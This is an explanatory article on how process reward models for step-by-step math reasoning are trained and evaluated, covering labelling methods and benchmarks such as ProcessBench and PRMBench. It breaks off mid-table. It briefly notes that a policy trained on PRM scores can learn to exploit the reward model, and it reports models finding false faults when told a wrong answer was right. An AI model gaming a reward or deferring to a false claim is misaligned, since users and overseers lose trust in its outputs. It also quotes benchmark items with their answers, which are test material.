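# Evaluating Process Reward Models: How Step-Level Verifiers of Reasoning Are Tested

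## What is a process reward model, and what is it supposed to measure?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution to a problem. A step is usually one line or paragraph, which a program separates at the line breaks. Large language models usually solve mathematical problems by writing out their working line by line, and an error in one line can make the later ones wrong. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single score to the finished solution, whereas a PRM's step scores can in principle show where the working went wrong. Both are verifiers, meaning models that judge solutions. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy model.

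Modern work starts with Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who trained a language model to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one the model scored highest. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on final answers with training on human judgements of individual steps, and found little difference in final answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with far more step labels and harder problems, and found that the process reward model did clearly better.

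### One solution, two verdicts

Lightman and colleagues print a solution to an easy problem, which asks for the average test score in a class of 30 where 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The policy model, a version of GPT-4, correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. In its seventh step it tries to simplify this and gets 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100, replacing one of the 100s with an 80. The later steps follow correctly from the wrong total of 2,500, so the solution ends with an average of 83.33 instead of 84.

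An ORM gives the whole solution one score, which should be low because the answer is wrong. A PRM scores each step, and should give the first six high scores and the seventh a low one. Lightman and colleagues report that their PRM did detect the mistake at step seven.

*Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), gives PRM and ORM scores for two solutions to the same problem. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the task is to find the 13th term. One solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d, where d is the common difference; the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The PRM gave this solution's first step 0.99, the step with the wrong sum 0.53, and the last step 0.38, while the ORM gave the whole solution 0.84. The other solution reaches the right answer, −18. Its printed PRM scores range from 0.85 to 0.99, but the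 ORM gave it only 0.73. So the ORM would have picked the wrong solution and the PRM the right one. The paper chose this example to showcase its PRM, and the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

### The definition

Write x for the problem and s₁, …, s_T for the steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, define the score of step t as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_1, \dots, s_t)\big) \in (0,1)$$

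where f_θ is a language model with a numerical output and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score depends on the problem and on all the steps so far, and on nothing that comes later. Training pushes r_t towards a label y_t by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big].$$

A generative PRM first writes out a check of the step. Its score is the probability it then assigns to the verdict "yes" rather than "no".

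The labels, not the formula, determine what r_t means. Uesato and colleagues label a step "correct" only if all the steps up to that point are correct. Lightman and colleagues train only up to the first wrong step and ignore the rest. Both choices assume that once a step is wrong, every later step counts as wrong too, an assumption that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe as common in the field in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. In the class-average solution, the final division of 2,500 by 30 therefore counts as wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The convention fits badly with solutions in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, as models trained to reason at length often do.

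### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of step labels is a human annotator. For PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also moves the solution forward. All other steps are negative, so a true but unreasonable step can be negative. The annotators knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favor one method. For most of the project, they saw mainly solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, though 73.1% of the steps are correct.

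Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the slightly different task of finding the first "major mistake". They defined this as either a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo before reaching the solution, so even human labels depend partly on a judgement about where a solution is heading.

Human labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues replaced them with Monte Carlo labels, which need only the right final answer. Their program takes a solution up to step t, has a language model (the "completer") finish it N times, and counts how many of the resulting answers a₁, …, a_N match the right answer a*. The soft label is the share that match:

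$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

A step's hard label is 1 if at least one of its completions matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues say they are measuring a step's potential to lead to the correct answer. They also annotated 160 steps by hand, and with four completions per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time.

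More completions made the hard labels worse, because a bad step needs only one successful completion to be labelled good. If each completion from a bad step succeeds with probability q, the hard label after N completions is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.1, that is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. With enough completions, almost any bad step will enter the training data as a good one. The soft label does not have this problem, since it approaches q as N grows.

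A third source of step labels is a language model acting as judge. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, judge whether each step in 860,000 solutions was correct. Like a human label, this kind of label is about correctness, but any mistake the judge misses is labeled "correct" in the training data. When the team kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the error in the same place, about 40% of the data remained. In their experiments, the PRM trained on human labels was best at locating errors, while the one trained on Monte Carlo labels was best at choosing answers.

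### Correct steps and promising steps

"This step is correct" and "this solution is likely to end well from here" are different claims. The first is about the mathematics on the page. The second is about the future, and also about whoever is going to write the rest. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the value of the solution up to step t is

$$Q^{\pi}(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{final answer is right} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\big)$$

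where π is the model that completes the solution. Change π and the value changes, while the correctness of the step stays as it was. A model that estimates this quantity is a value model.

A correct step can have a very low value. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solution their PRM selected begins by observing, correctly, that 100 degrees is not a special angle and that some trigonometric identities will be needed. The policy model solves this problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, because it is hard to see which identities help, and such a general observation is unlikely to have improved the odds much. If the chance of success after this step is still 0.1%, there is a more than 99% chance that eight Monte Carlo completions will all fail, in which case the step's hard label will be "incorrect".

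A wrong step can also have a high value. In the class average problem, which the policy model gets right 93.5% of the time, a stronger model could be made to continue from the faulty seventh step. It gets 83.33 if it simply carries on, but it gets the correct answer, 84, if it adds up the scores again from the problem statement, as a careful solver might. If it does this nine times in ten, the faulty step has a value of 0.9 and a hard label of 1.

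Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. On their view, training a "PRM" on Monte Carlo labels brings value estimation into a model meant to judge correctness. Other papers use the terms less strictly. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, call their verifier a PRM and say in the same passage that its scores are value estimates. Uesato and colleagues point out that an ORM's score halfway through a solution estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which makes the ORM a value model as well.

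Whether correctness is even the right target is a matter of dispute. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it is not, at least when the aim is to get more right answers, because a model may have to pass through trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to a solution. They do not want raw value either. Their objection is that value mixes up the merit of a step with the merit of the position it started from. In their example one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one, and a search that ranks by value keeps the first and throws away the second. They propose to reward progress instead, the change in value that a step brings about:

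$$A^{\mu}(s_t) = Q^{\mu}(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) - Q^{\mu}(x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Here μ is a separate "prover" model. A prover so strong that it can solve the problem from any step, or so weak that it can solve it from none, shows no progress at any step, good or bad.

The argument for scoring steps by correctness is that some uses require sound reasoning as well as right answers. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a student needs working that is correct throughout, and where checking only the final answer would miss a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. For that purpose, a high score on a wrong step is an error even if the solution can still recover from it. The two sides seem to disagree because they want different things from the score, not because either is confused.

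### From step scores to a chosen answer

The most common way to use a verifier is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one with the highest score. An ORM gives each solution a single score, but a PRM scores every step, so it needs an aggregation rule to combine the step scores into one number. The usual rules take the minimum, the product or the last score, and each can select a different solution. The example below uses invented scores.

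| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.32 | **0.90** |
| B | 0.80 at each of 4 steps | 0.80 | **0.41** | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 at each of 8 steps | **0.85** | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The minimum selects C, whose lowest step score is the highest. The product selects B, and C comes last because it has twice as many scores to multiply. Using only the last score selects A and leaves out the doubtful third step.

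Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean. Suppose r_t is the probability that step t is correct given that the earlier steps were. Then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the product for this reason, although later papers often say they used the minimum. If r_t is a value instead, the last score already estimates whether the finished solution is right, and multiplying by the earlier scores counts earlier uncertainty again. Snell and colleagues did find that the last score worked best for their Monte Carlo PRM, and they suspect the labels are the reason. In practice, the rule often matters less than the table suggests. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Lee and colleagues also found only marginal differences.

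Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is an alternative to best-of-N that needs no verifier. It samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer. Suppose eight solutions to the class-average problem give 83.33 four times, 84 three times and 82 once. Majority voting returns 83.33, which is wrong. Best-of-8 returns the correct answer, 84, if any of the three solutions ending in 84 has the highest score. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the scores of the solutions that give each answer and returning the answer with the highest total. If the solutions ending in 84 score 0.8 each and those ending in 83.33 score 0.4 each, 84 beats 83.33 by 2.4 to 1.6.

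Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the right answer. No method of choosing among those solutions can score higher than this. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that applies to the hard Monte Carlo label. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over seven test sets, majority voting scored 66.2% and coverage was 74.7%, so a perfect verifier could have gained 8.5 points over majority voting.

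### Three uses and what each one needs

Choosing among finished solutions is the least demanding use of a verifier, because it only has to rank a right solution above the wrong ones for the same problem. It doesn't matter if all its scores on hard problems are too low, or if it gives a bad solution a low score for the wrong reason.

Guiding a search means scoring solutions before they are finished. The standard method is step-level beam search, which Snell and colleagues run with N candidates and a beam width M. With N = 16 and M = 4 it goes like this:

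1. The policy model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M = 4.
3. The policy model writes M = 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Scoring, cutting and continuing repeat until the solutions end or the search reaches 40 rounds.

Weighted voting then picks an answer from the finished solutions. During the search, the PRM has to predict which beginnings will work out, even when they take quite different approaches, so value or progress seems a more natural target than correctness. False negatives are also a serious problem here, because once the program drops a good beginning, it loses that approach unless the policy model happens to have written something similar elsewhere in the beam.

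When a PRM is used to train a policy model, its scores serve as rewards. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning that gives a reward after each step, instead of the usual single reward at the end of the solution. Uesato and colleagues have the policy model propose 96 candidates for each step, keep the one the PRM scores highest, and then train the policy model to imitate the resulting solutions. Both methods change the policy model in whatever ways raise the score, including ways that don't improve its mathematics. The scores therefore have to stay accurate on solutions unlike any in the PRM's own training data. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs are learned models rather than ground truth, so they can be biased or badly calibrated, and a policy can learn to exploit them. A program that compares final answers is much harder to exploit, but it doesn't evaluate individual steps.

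### The problem sets

Most of the evidence on PRMs comes from mathematics, where a program can check a final answer cheaply. A handful of problem sets recur.

- **GSM8K**, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. It is now too easy for many purposes: *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) dropped it because both of the models under test were already close to the ceiling.
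- **MATH**, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Many papers use only MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back from their training data.
- **OlympiadBench**, from *OlympiadBench* (2024), has 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese. Some 57% of them include images, so tests of text-only models use a much smaller part.
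- **Omni-MATH**, from *Omni-MATH* (2024), has 4,428 olympiad-level problems, all in text, from more than 33 areas of mathematics.
- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour paper of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as *TeamTR* (2026) describes it. There are two papers a year, so a year's set has only 30 problems and a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points.

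## How is the ability to find the first wrong step tested?

The most direct test of a PRM is to give it solutions in which experts have located the first error and count how often it finds the same one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out the usual form of this test in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier receives a problem and a solution with steps s₀, …, s_{n−1}, and must output one integer from −1 to n − 1. An output of 2 means the earliest error is in s₂, the third paragraph of the solution, and −1 means every step is correct.

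One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution, by a small general-purpose model called Qwen2-7B-Instruct, goes like this:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

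The identity in step 2 is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. For example, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos(−28°) is about +0.88. The solution therefore leads toward n = 28, but the correct answer is 152. Only the output 2 earns credit.

Step 3 is true on its own but relies on the false identity, like the final division in the class-average solution. Annotators could easily disagree about such a step, so Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write the usual labelling convention as a label z_t, which is 1 if there is an error anywhere up to step t and 0 otherwise, so z_{t+1} is never smaller than z_t. The cosine solution has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, and the position of the first 1 determines the whole sequence.

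What counts as an error is more open to disagreement. The ProcessBench guidelines list mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, and also "completeness" errors, such as a missing condition or justification that affects whether the solution is valid. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of 237 physics solutions written by three frontier models, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark only false claims. The annotators did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its proof was missing. A solution with a gap could therefore contain an error under the ProcessBench guidelines but not under the physics study's rules.

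### How ProcessBench was built

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Some models put a blank line after every equation, while others write half a solution as a single paragraph. To make the steps comparable, Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones where each logical step ends. The model also changed the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so the team removed every solution whose final answer had changed.

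They then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who had first passed an exam, looked for the earliest error in each solution. The experts hesitated over olympiad problems they did not know how to solve, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to still check each step.

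Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. The team also discarded solutions that ended in a wrong answer but in which the experts found no error (under 1%). In total, the team discarded about 30% of all solutions during annotation. The table gives the remaining cases and how often the first three experts were unanimous.

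| Subset | Solutions with an error | Solutions without | Unanimous, with an error | Unanimous, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Solutions with an error outnumber those without because some reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Agreement falls as the problems get harder, and it is much lower on solutions with an error because the experts must also agree on which step is the first wrong one. These percentages also exclude the discarded solutions, on which agreement was worst. If the discarded 30% had been spread evenly, the first three experts would have been unanimous on only about a third of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they read.

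### How the score works

Let A be a verifier's accuracy on the solutions with an error, where only the exact step counts, and C its accuracy on the solutions without one, where only −1 counts. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K has A = 53.1% and C = 95.3% on the GSM8K subset. Its F1 is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / 148.4 = 68.2, which is below the ordinary average of 74.2 because the harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers.

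A verifier that always outputs −1 shows the reason for using F1 rather than plain accuracy. It has C = 100% and A = 0, so its F1 is 0. Its plain accuracy would be 48% on GSM8K, where 193 of the 400 solutions are correct, and 24% on Omni-MATH, because those are the shares of correct solutions. A verifier that always blames the first step also has an F1 of 0, because it never accepts a correct solution. One that guesses evenly among the nine possible outputs for an eight-step solution gets about 11%.

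The F1 does not reveal which kind of mistake a verifier makes. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained a PRM from the same base model and the same human-labelled dataset as Zheng's team. The main difference is that theirs predicts a graded score, where the earlier one chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". On OlympiadBench the results are:

| PRM | Accuracy with an error (A) | Accuracy without (C) | F1 |
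|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to classify | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |
| Trained to predict a graded score | 48.4% | 56.0% | 52.0 |

The F1 scores are 1.3 points apart, but the classifier raises a false alarm on 13% of correct solutions and the other PRM on 44%. If nine in ten of the solutions to be checked are correct, the classifier gives the right output 82% of the time and the other PRM 55%. If only one in ten is correct, the other PRM does better, at 49% to the classifier's 41%. Anyone choosing between the two needs to know A and C separately, and roughly how often the policy model's solutions are correct.

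The number A also gives a near miss the same score as a complete miss. A verifier that blames step 3 of the cosine solution gets no credit, even though a program choosing among finished solutions would be right to reject that solution. The exact position matters more for a student who wants to know where the reasoning failed, or for a search that goes back to the last good step. Yeadon and colleagues report separately whether a verifier flags a faulty solution at all and whether its flags come too early, on the right step or too late.

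Sampling error is also considerable. The GSM8K subset has 207 faulty solutions, so an accuracy of 53.1% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. On the three larger subsets, the margin is around 4 points.

### Turning scores into verdicts

A critic model, which is a general language model prompted to check the solution, writes down the number of the wrong step. A PRM gives every step a score r_t, and someone has to decide how low a score must be to count as an error. With a threshold τ, the output is the first step that falls below it:

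$$\hat{\imath} = \min\{\,t : r_t < \tau\,\}, \qquad \text{or } -1 \text{ if there is no such } t.$$

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the cosine solution the (invented) scores 0.97, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.62. With τ = 0.5 it outputs −1, with τ = 0.7 it outputs 2, and with τ = 0.95 it outputs 1. Only τ = 0.7 gives the right output. Raising the threshold can only reduce accuracy on correct solutions. Accuracy on faulty solutions usually rises at first, then falls as the PRM flags a step before the actual error in more of them.

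The best threshold also depends on solution length. A correct solution passes only if all its steps clear the threshold. If each correct step does so 98% of the time, independently of the others, a correct five-step solution passes 90% of the time and a fifteen-step one 74% of the time. So a threshold that suits GSM8K, where solutions have about five steps, is probably too strict for OlympiadBench, where they have about nine.

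Zheng and colleagues directly used the "correct" or "incorrect" predictions of PRMs trained as classifiers, with no tuning. Two Skywork PRMs give only numerical scores, so for each the team picked the threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset and applied it to all four subsets. They also calculated how each model would have performed with the best threshold for each subset. On OlympiadBench, the smaller Skywork model's accuracy on correct solutions would have risen from 26.0% to 47.5%, while its accuracy on faulty ones would have stayed almost the same (15.4% and 15.3%), raising its F1 from 19.3 to 23.1. Averaged over the four subsets, separate thresholds would have added about two points to each model's F1.

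Jia and colleagues followed the same procedure but tuned on the MATH subset. They chose thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 for three rival methods with numerical scores, based on F1 on that subset. Their own PRM is a classifier and needs no threshold, but it has a training setting that controls how blame for a wrong answer is spread over the steps. They chose its value from twenty candidates, also based on F1 on MATH.

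Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers set the threshold on different datasets. When the threshold comes from GSM8K, the GSM8K score is no longer a test on unseen data, and the same is true of MATH in the later paper. A threshold from MATH may also work better on olympiad problems, which are closer to MATH than to GSM8K in difficulty and length. The results table of Jia and colleagues reprints scores for several public PRMs from earlier work, next to the ones they tuned themselves. With the larger of their two base models, the new method leads the next best by 2.1 points in average F1, and the Skywork figures suggest that the threshold alone could produce a gap of about two points.

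Critic models don't need a threshold, but their scores depend on other settings. Zheng's team found that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, had an average F1 of 71.5 when they took the majority verdict from eight attempts, but 49.1 when it made a single attempt, always choosing the most probable next word.

### Planting errors instead of finding them

Expert labels are slow to collect and don't let researchers control which kinds of error appear. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead took PRM800K solutions that human annotators had marked correct throughout and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels in nine categories.

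| Group | Category | What the test solution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that add nothing and could be removed |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here |
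| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that still looks right |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | No error, but a different correct route to the answer |

Each of the first eight categories has about 750 cases, and the last has 165. For the last category, the reasoning model QwQ wrote alternative solutions and the team filtered out the wrong ones. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the dataset. They judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable, and over 98% of the altered solutions to be different from the originals. If the rest of the dataset is similar, up to 8% of the cases may not contain the flaw that the label describes, or may contain it in an unrealistic form. Three other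 volunteers took a sample of the test and scored 83.8, so a score near 100 is probably out of reach.

The scoring differs from ProcessBench too. The PRM has to judge every step, and a threshold specific to each model turns its scores into verdicts. *PRMBench* then combines two ordinary F1 scores, one that treats correct steps as the class to find and one that treats wrong steps that way:

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 F_1^{\text{neg}} + w_2 F_1^{\text{pos}}$$

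Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to separate the models as clearly as possible. Pisano and Navigli describe the score as a plain average, which would make each weight one half. With those weights, a verifier that accepts every step gets a PRMScore of about 46. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so about 84% of the verifier's verdicts are right. Its F1 is about 91 on correct steps and 0 on wrong steps. The same verifier gets 0 on ProcessBench, so a PRMScore of 50 is not comparable to a ProcessBench F1 of 50.

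When errors are planted, the tester knows where each one is without asking a panel of mathematicians, and can include the same number of cases in every category. The test can also show whether a PRM is good at detecting contradictions but bad at detecting missing premises. ProcessBench cannot show this because its annotators did not record error types.

But planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own, an objection Yeadon and colleagues raise against inserted flaws in general. The PRMBench statistics show some sign of a difference. On average, the first wrong step is number 7.8, and only about one of the five or six steps after it is labelled wrong. In a natural solution, a wrong total usually makes every step that depends on it wrong, as the wrong identity did in the cosine problem. Many of the planted errors seem to leave the rest of the solution unchanged. The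 usual training convention implies that a PRM should give low scores to everything after the first error, and a PRM that has learned to do so would lose marks here.

Two of the nine categories also test something other than correctness. A redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained to recognise true steps can be expected to accept it. The solutions come from PRM800K, so the training data of any PRM trained on that dataset may have included the originals. Pisano and Navigli exclude such models when they use PRMBench.

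Neither kind of test can replace the other. Planted errors help show which flaws a PRM tends to miss, but natural errors are better evidence of how often it will catch the errors of an actual policy model.

### Earlier tests and other subjects

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used the first-error task before ProcessBench did. Their paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, introduced the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset, which has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing nested brackets. In one example, the model has to put four words in alphabetical order, and the first mistake is a step that leaves out "hypochlorite".

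The test uses puzzles that anyone can check. A program labelled most of the bracket problems, and at least three people without special training labelled each of the other problems. Their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got only 52.87% right, so ambiguous labels can't have been the main reason for its failures. Later reasoning models locate these errors much better, according to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026).

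Tyen and colleagues also compared three ways of asking a model to find the wrong step: naming it after reading the whole solution, answering yes or no for each step in turn, or writing out a check of each step before deciding. Accuracy on solutions without a mistake fell considerably from the first method to the last. They attribute the drop to the extra calls, since each one gives the model another chance to find fault. The same effect makes long solutions fail a fixed threshold.

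MR-Ben is the main test of this kind for subjects beyond mathematics. It grew out of *MR-GSM8K* (2023), by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, which had models grade solutions to school problems instead of solving them. Models that were close to GPT-4 at solving the problems scored more than 20 points below it at grading. MR-Ben extends the idea to 5,975 questions in fields such as physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and programming. According to *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model must find the error, explain it and correct it. In one item, the error is an inverted ratio in Graham's law, which relates a gas's molecular mass to how fast it escapes through a small hole.

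A PRM that outputs only numbers cannot explain or correct errors, so Pisano and Navigli use only the error-finding part of MR-Ben and score it with the ProcessBench F1. The scores then have the same form across subjects, but they can't be compared with MR-Ben results for language models that did the full task. A newer benchmark, *LSR-Ben* (2026), tests whether models can find the first error in logical and scientific reasoning. Three annotators label each solution and review each other's labels when they conflict.

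### How far the labels can be trusted

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems, and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed the hardest cases. The physics study by Yeadon's team measured how often annotators disagree in a pilot where six people independently judged 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% when a difference of one step was allowed. In the main study, the researchers compared human labels with labels from a structured debate between two language models. When both labels marked a step, they matched 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance.

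Frontier physics questions are harder to judge than most of ProcessBench, and ProcessBench keeps only labels on which three experts agreed, so its error rate should be much lower than these figures suggest. But if even one in ten faulty solutions had its label on the wrong step, a perfect verifier would get A = 90% and C = 100%, for an F1 of 94.7. Errors at that rate hardly matter when comparing verifiers that score 40 and 60, but they matter a good deal when both score above 90.

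Giving annotators the reference solution is another possible source of error. Yeadon and colleagues gave language models entirely correct physics solutions but told them that a different, wrong answer was right. The models flagged far more of these solutions than before, and in 83% of the new cases they placed the error in a step before the conclusion. The experiment did not test people, and trained mathematicians with a correct reference solution are in a much better position. Still, the result is a reason to worry that annotators who know the expected answer will find fault with a step that merely takes a different route.

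Errors also tend to come early. In ProcessBench, a large share are in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 for the two olympiad sets. In *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark that covers several scientific disciplines and includes images, errors also peak in steps 0 to 3. Looking only for the first error explains part of this pattern. If every step has the same chance h of being wrong, the chance that the first error is in step t is h(1 − h)^t, which is largest at step 0 and falls with each later step. A verifier can therefore improve its score somewhat by using position alone and flagging early steps more readily.

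More seriously, there is little evidence about errors deep in a long solution. Only about 140 of the 2,221 faulty solutions in ProcessBench have fifteen steps or more, while reasoning models often write far longer ones. Song's team found that the PRMs Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval got better at recognising planted errors the later they came, whereas commercial language models did about equally well throughout. Results on short solutions may therefore overestimate or underestimate performance on long ones.

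The score also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Step 2 of the cosine solution states the false identity and then applies it to 208°. If the reformatting model had split these into two steps, the label would stay on the identity, and a verifier that flagged an error only at cos 208° = cos(−28°) would be one step late and get no credit. With the actual division, the same verifier is correct. Finer steps also create more chances for a false alarm. The reformatting in ProcessBench makes the test fairer between solutions, but in use a PRM has to handle whatever line breaks the policy model produces.

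Solutions that correct themselves are the hardest case for this approach. Ordinary instruction-following models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, and such models mostly work from one step to the next without going back. When a reasoning model writes a wrong total and corrects it later, the first-error label stays on the wrong total. Jia's formal version of the rule has the same consequence, since z_t can never return to 0, and the main part of that paper considers only solutions without self-correction.

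Yeadon's team had to give their annotators a rule for exploratory reasoning, which had caused the most disagreement in the pilot discussions. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is, even if the solution never uses it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, labels every step instead of only the first error. A later step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it retracts the mistake or does not use it.

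A solution might contain an error in step 4, a retraction in step 6 and a valid proof from there on. The first-error rule gives it the same label as a solution that never recovers from step 4. Labels for every step can distinguish the two, but annotators must then decide whether each later step depends on the mistake. The first-error rule is still adequate for checking that everything in the solution is true. But if the purpose is to decide whether the finished argument holds, the rule will count a verifier as wrong for accepting a solution in which the error was already corrected.

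## Do trained step classifiers find errors better than prompted language models?

Trained step classifiers find errors far better than ordinary prompted language models of the same size. They do worse than the strongest reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, and the gap is large on difficult proofs.

### One reading or a written check

A classifier PRM is a language model whose last layer outputs scores instead of words. Zheng and colleagues built theirs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs two numbers after each step, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and trained the result on the human labels of PRM800K. The PRM scores every step in a single pass through the problem and solution, without generating any text. Because it reads from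 left to right, no score can depend on a later step.

A critic model receives the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to review them and end with the number of the first wrong one. Zheng and colleagues reproduce the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview's review of the cosine solution. The model accepted steps 0 and 1, went through several related identities at step 2, and then tried θ = 30°. Since cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, the identity in step 2 is false, and the model answered 2. A classifier can't write out a trial calculation like this and can use only what it computes internally in one pass.

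Like a prompted critic, a generative PRM writes out its check, but it is trained for the task. In principle, it combines the advantages of the classifier and the critic, though its compute per check is closer to the critic's.

### Two years of ProcessBench scores

The table gives average ProcessBench F1 over the four subsets. The open critic QwQ-32B-Preview was scored on its majority vote over eight judgments of each solution, while GPT-4o and o1-mini judged each solution once.

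| Verifier | How it judges | Published | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | One pass | Dec 2024 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | One pass | Dec 2024 | 31.5 |
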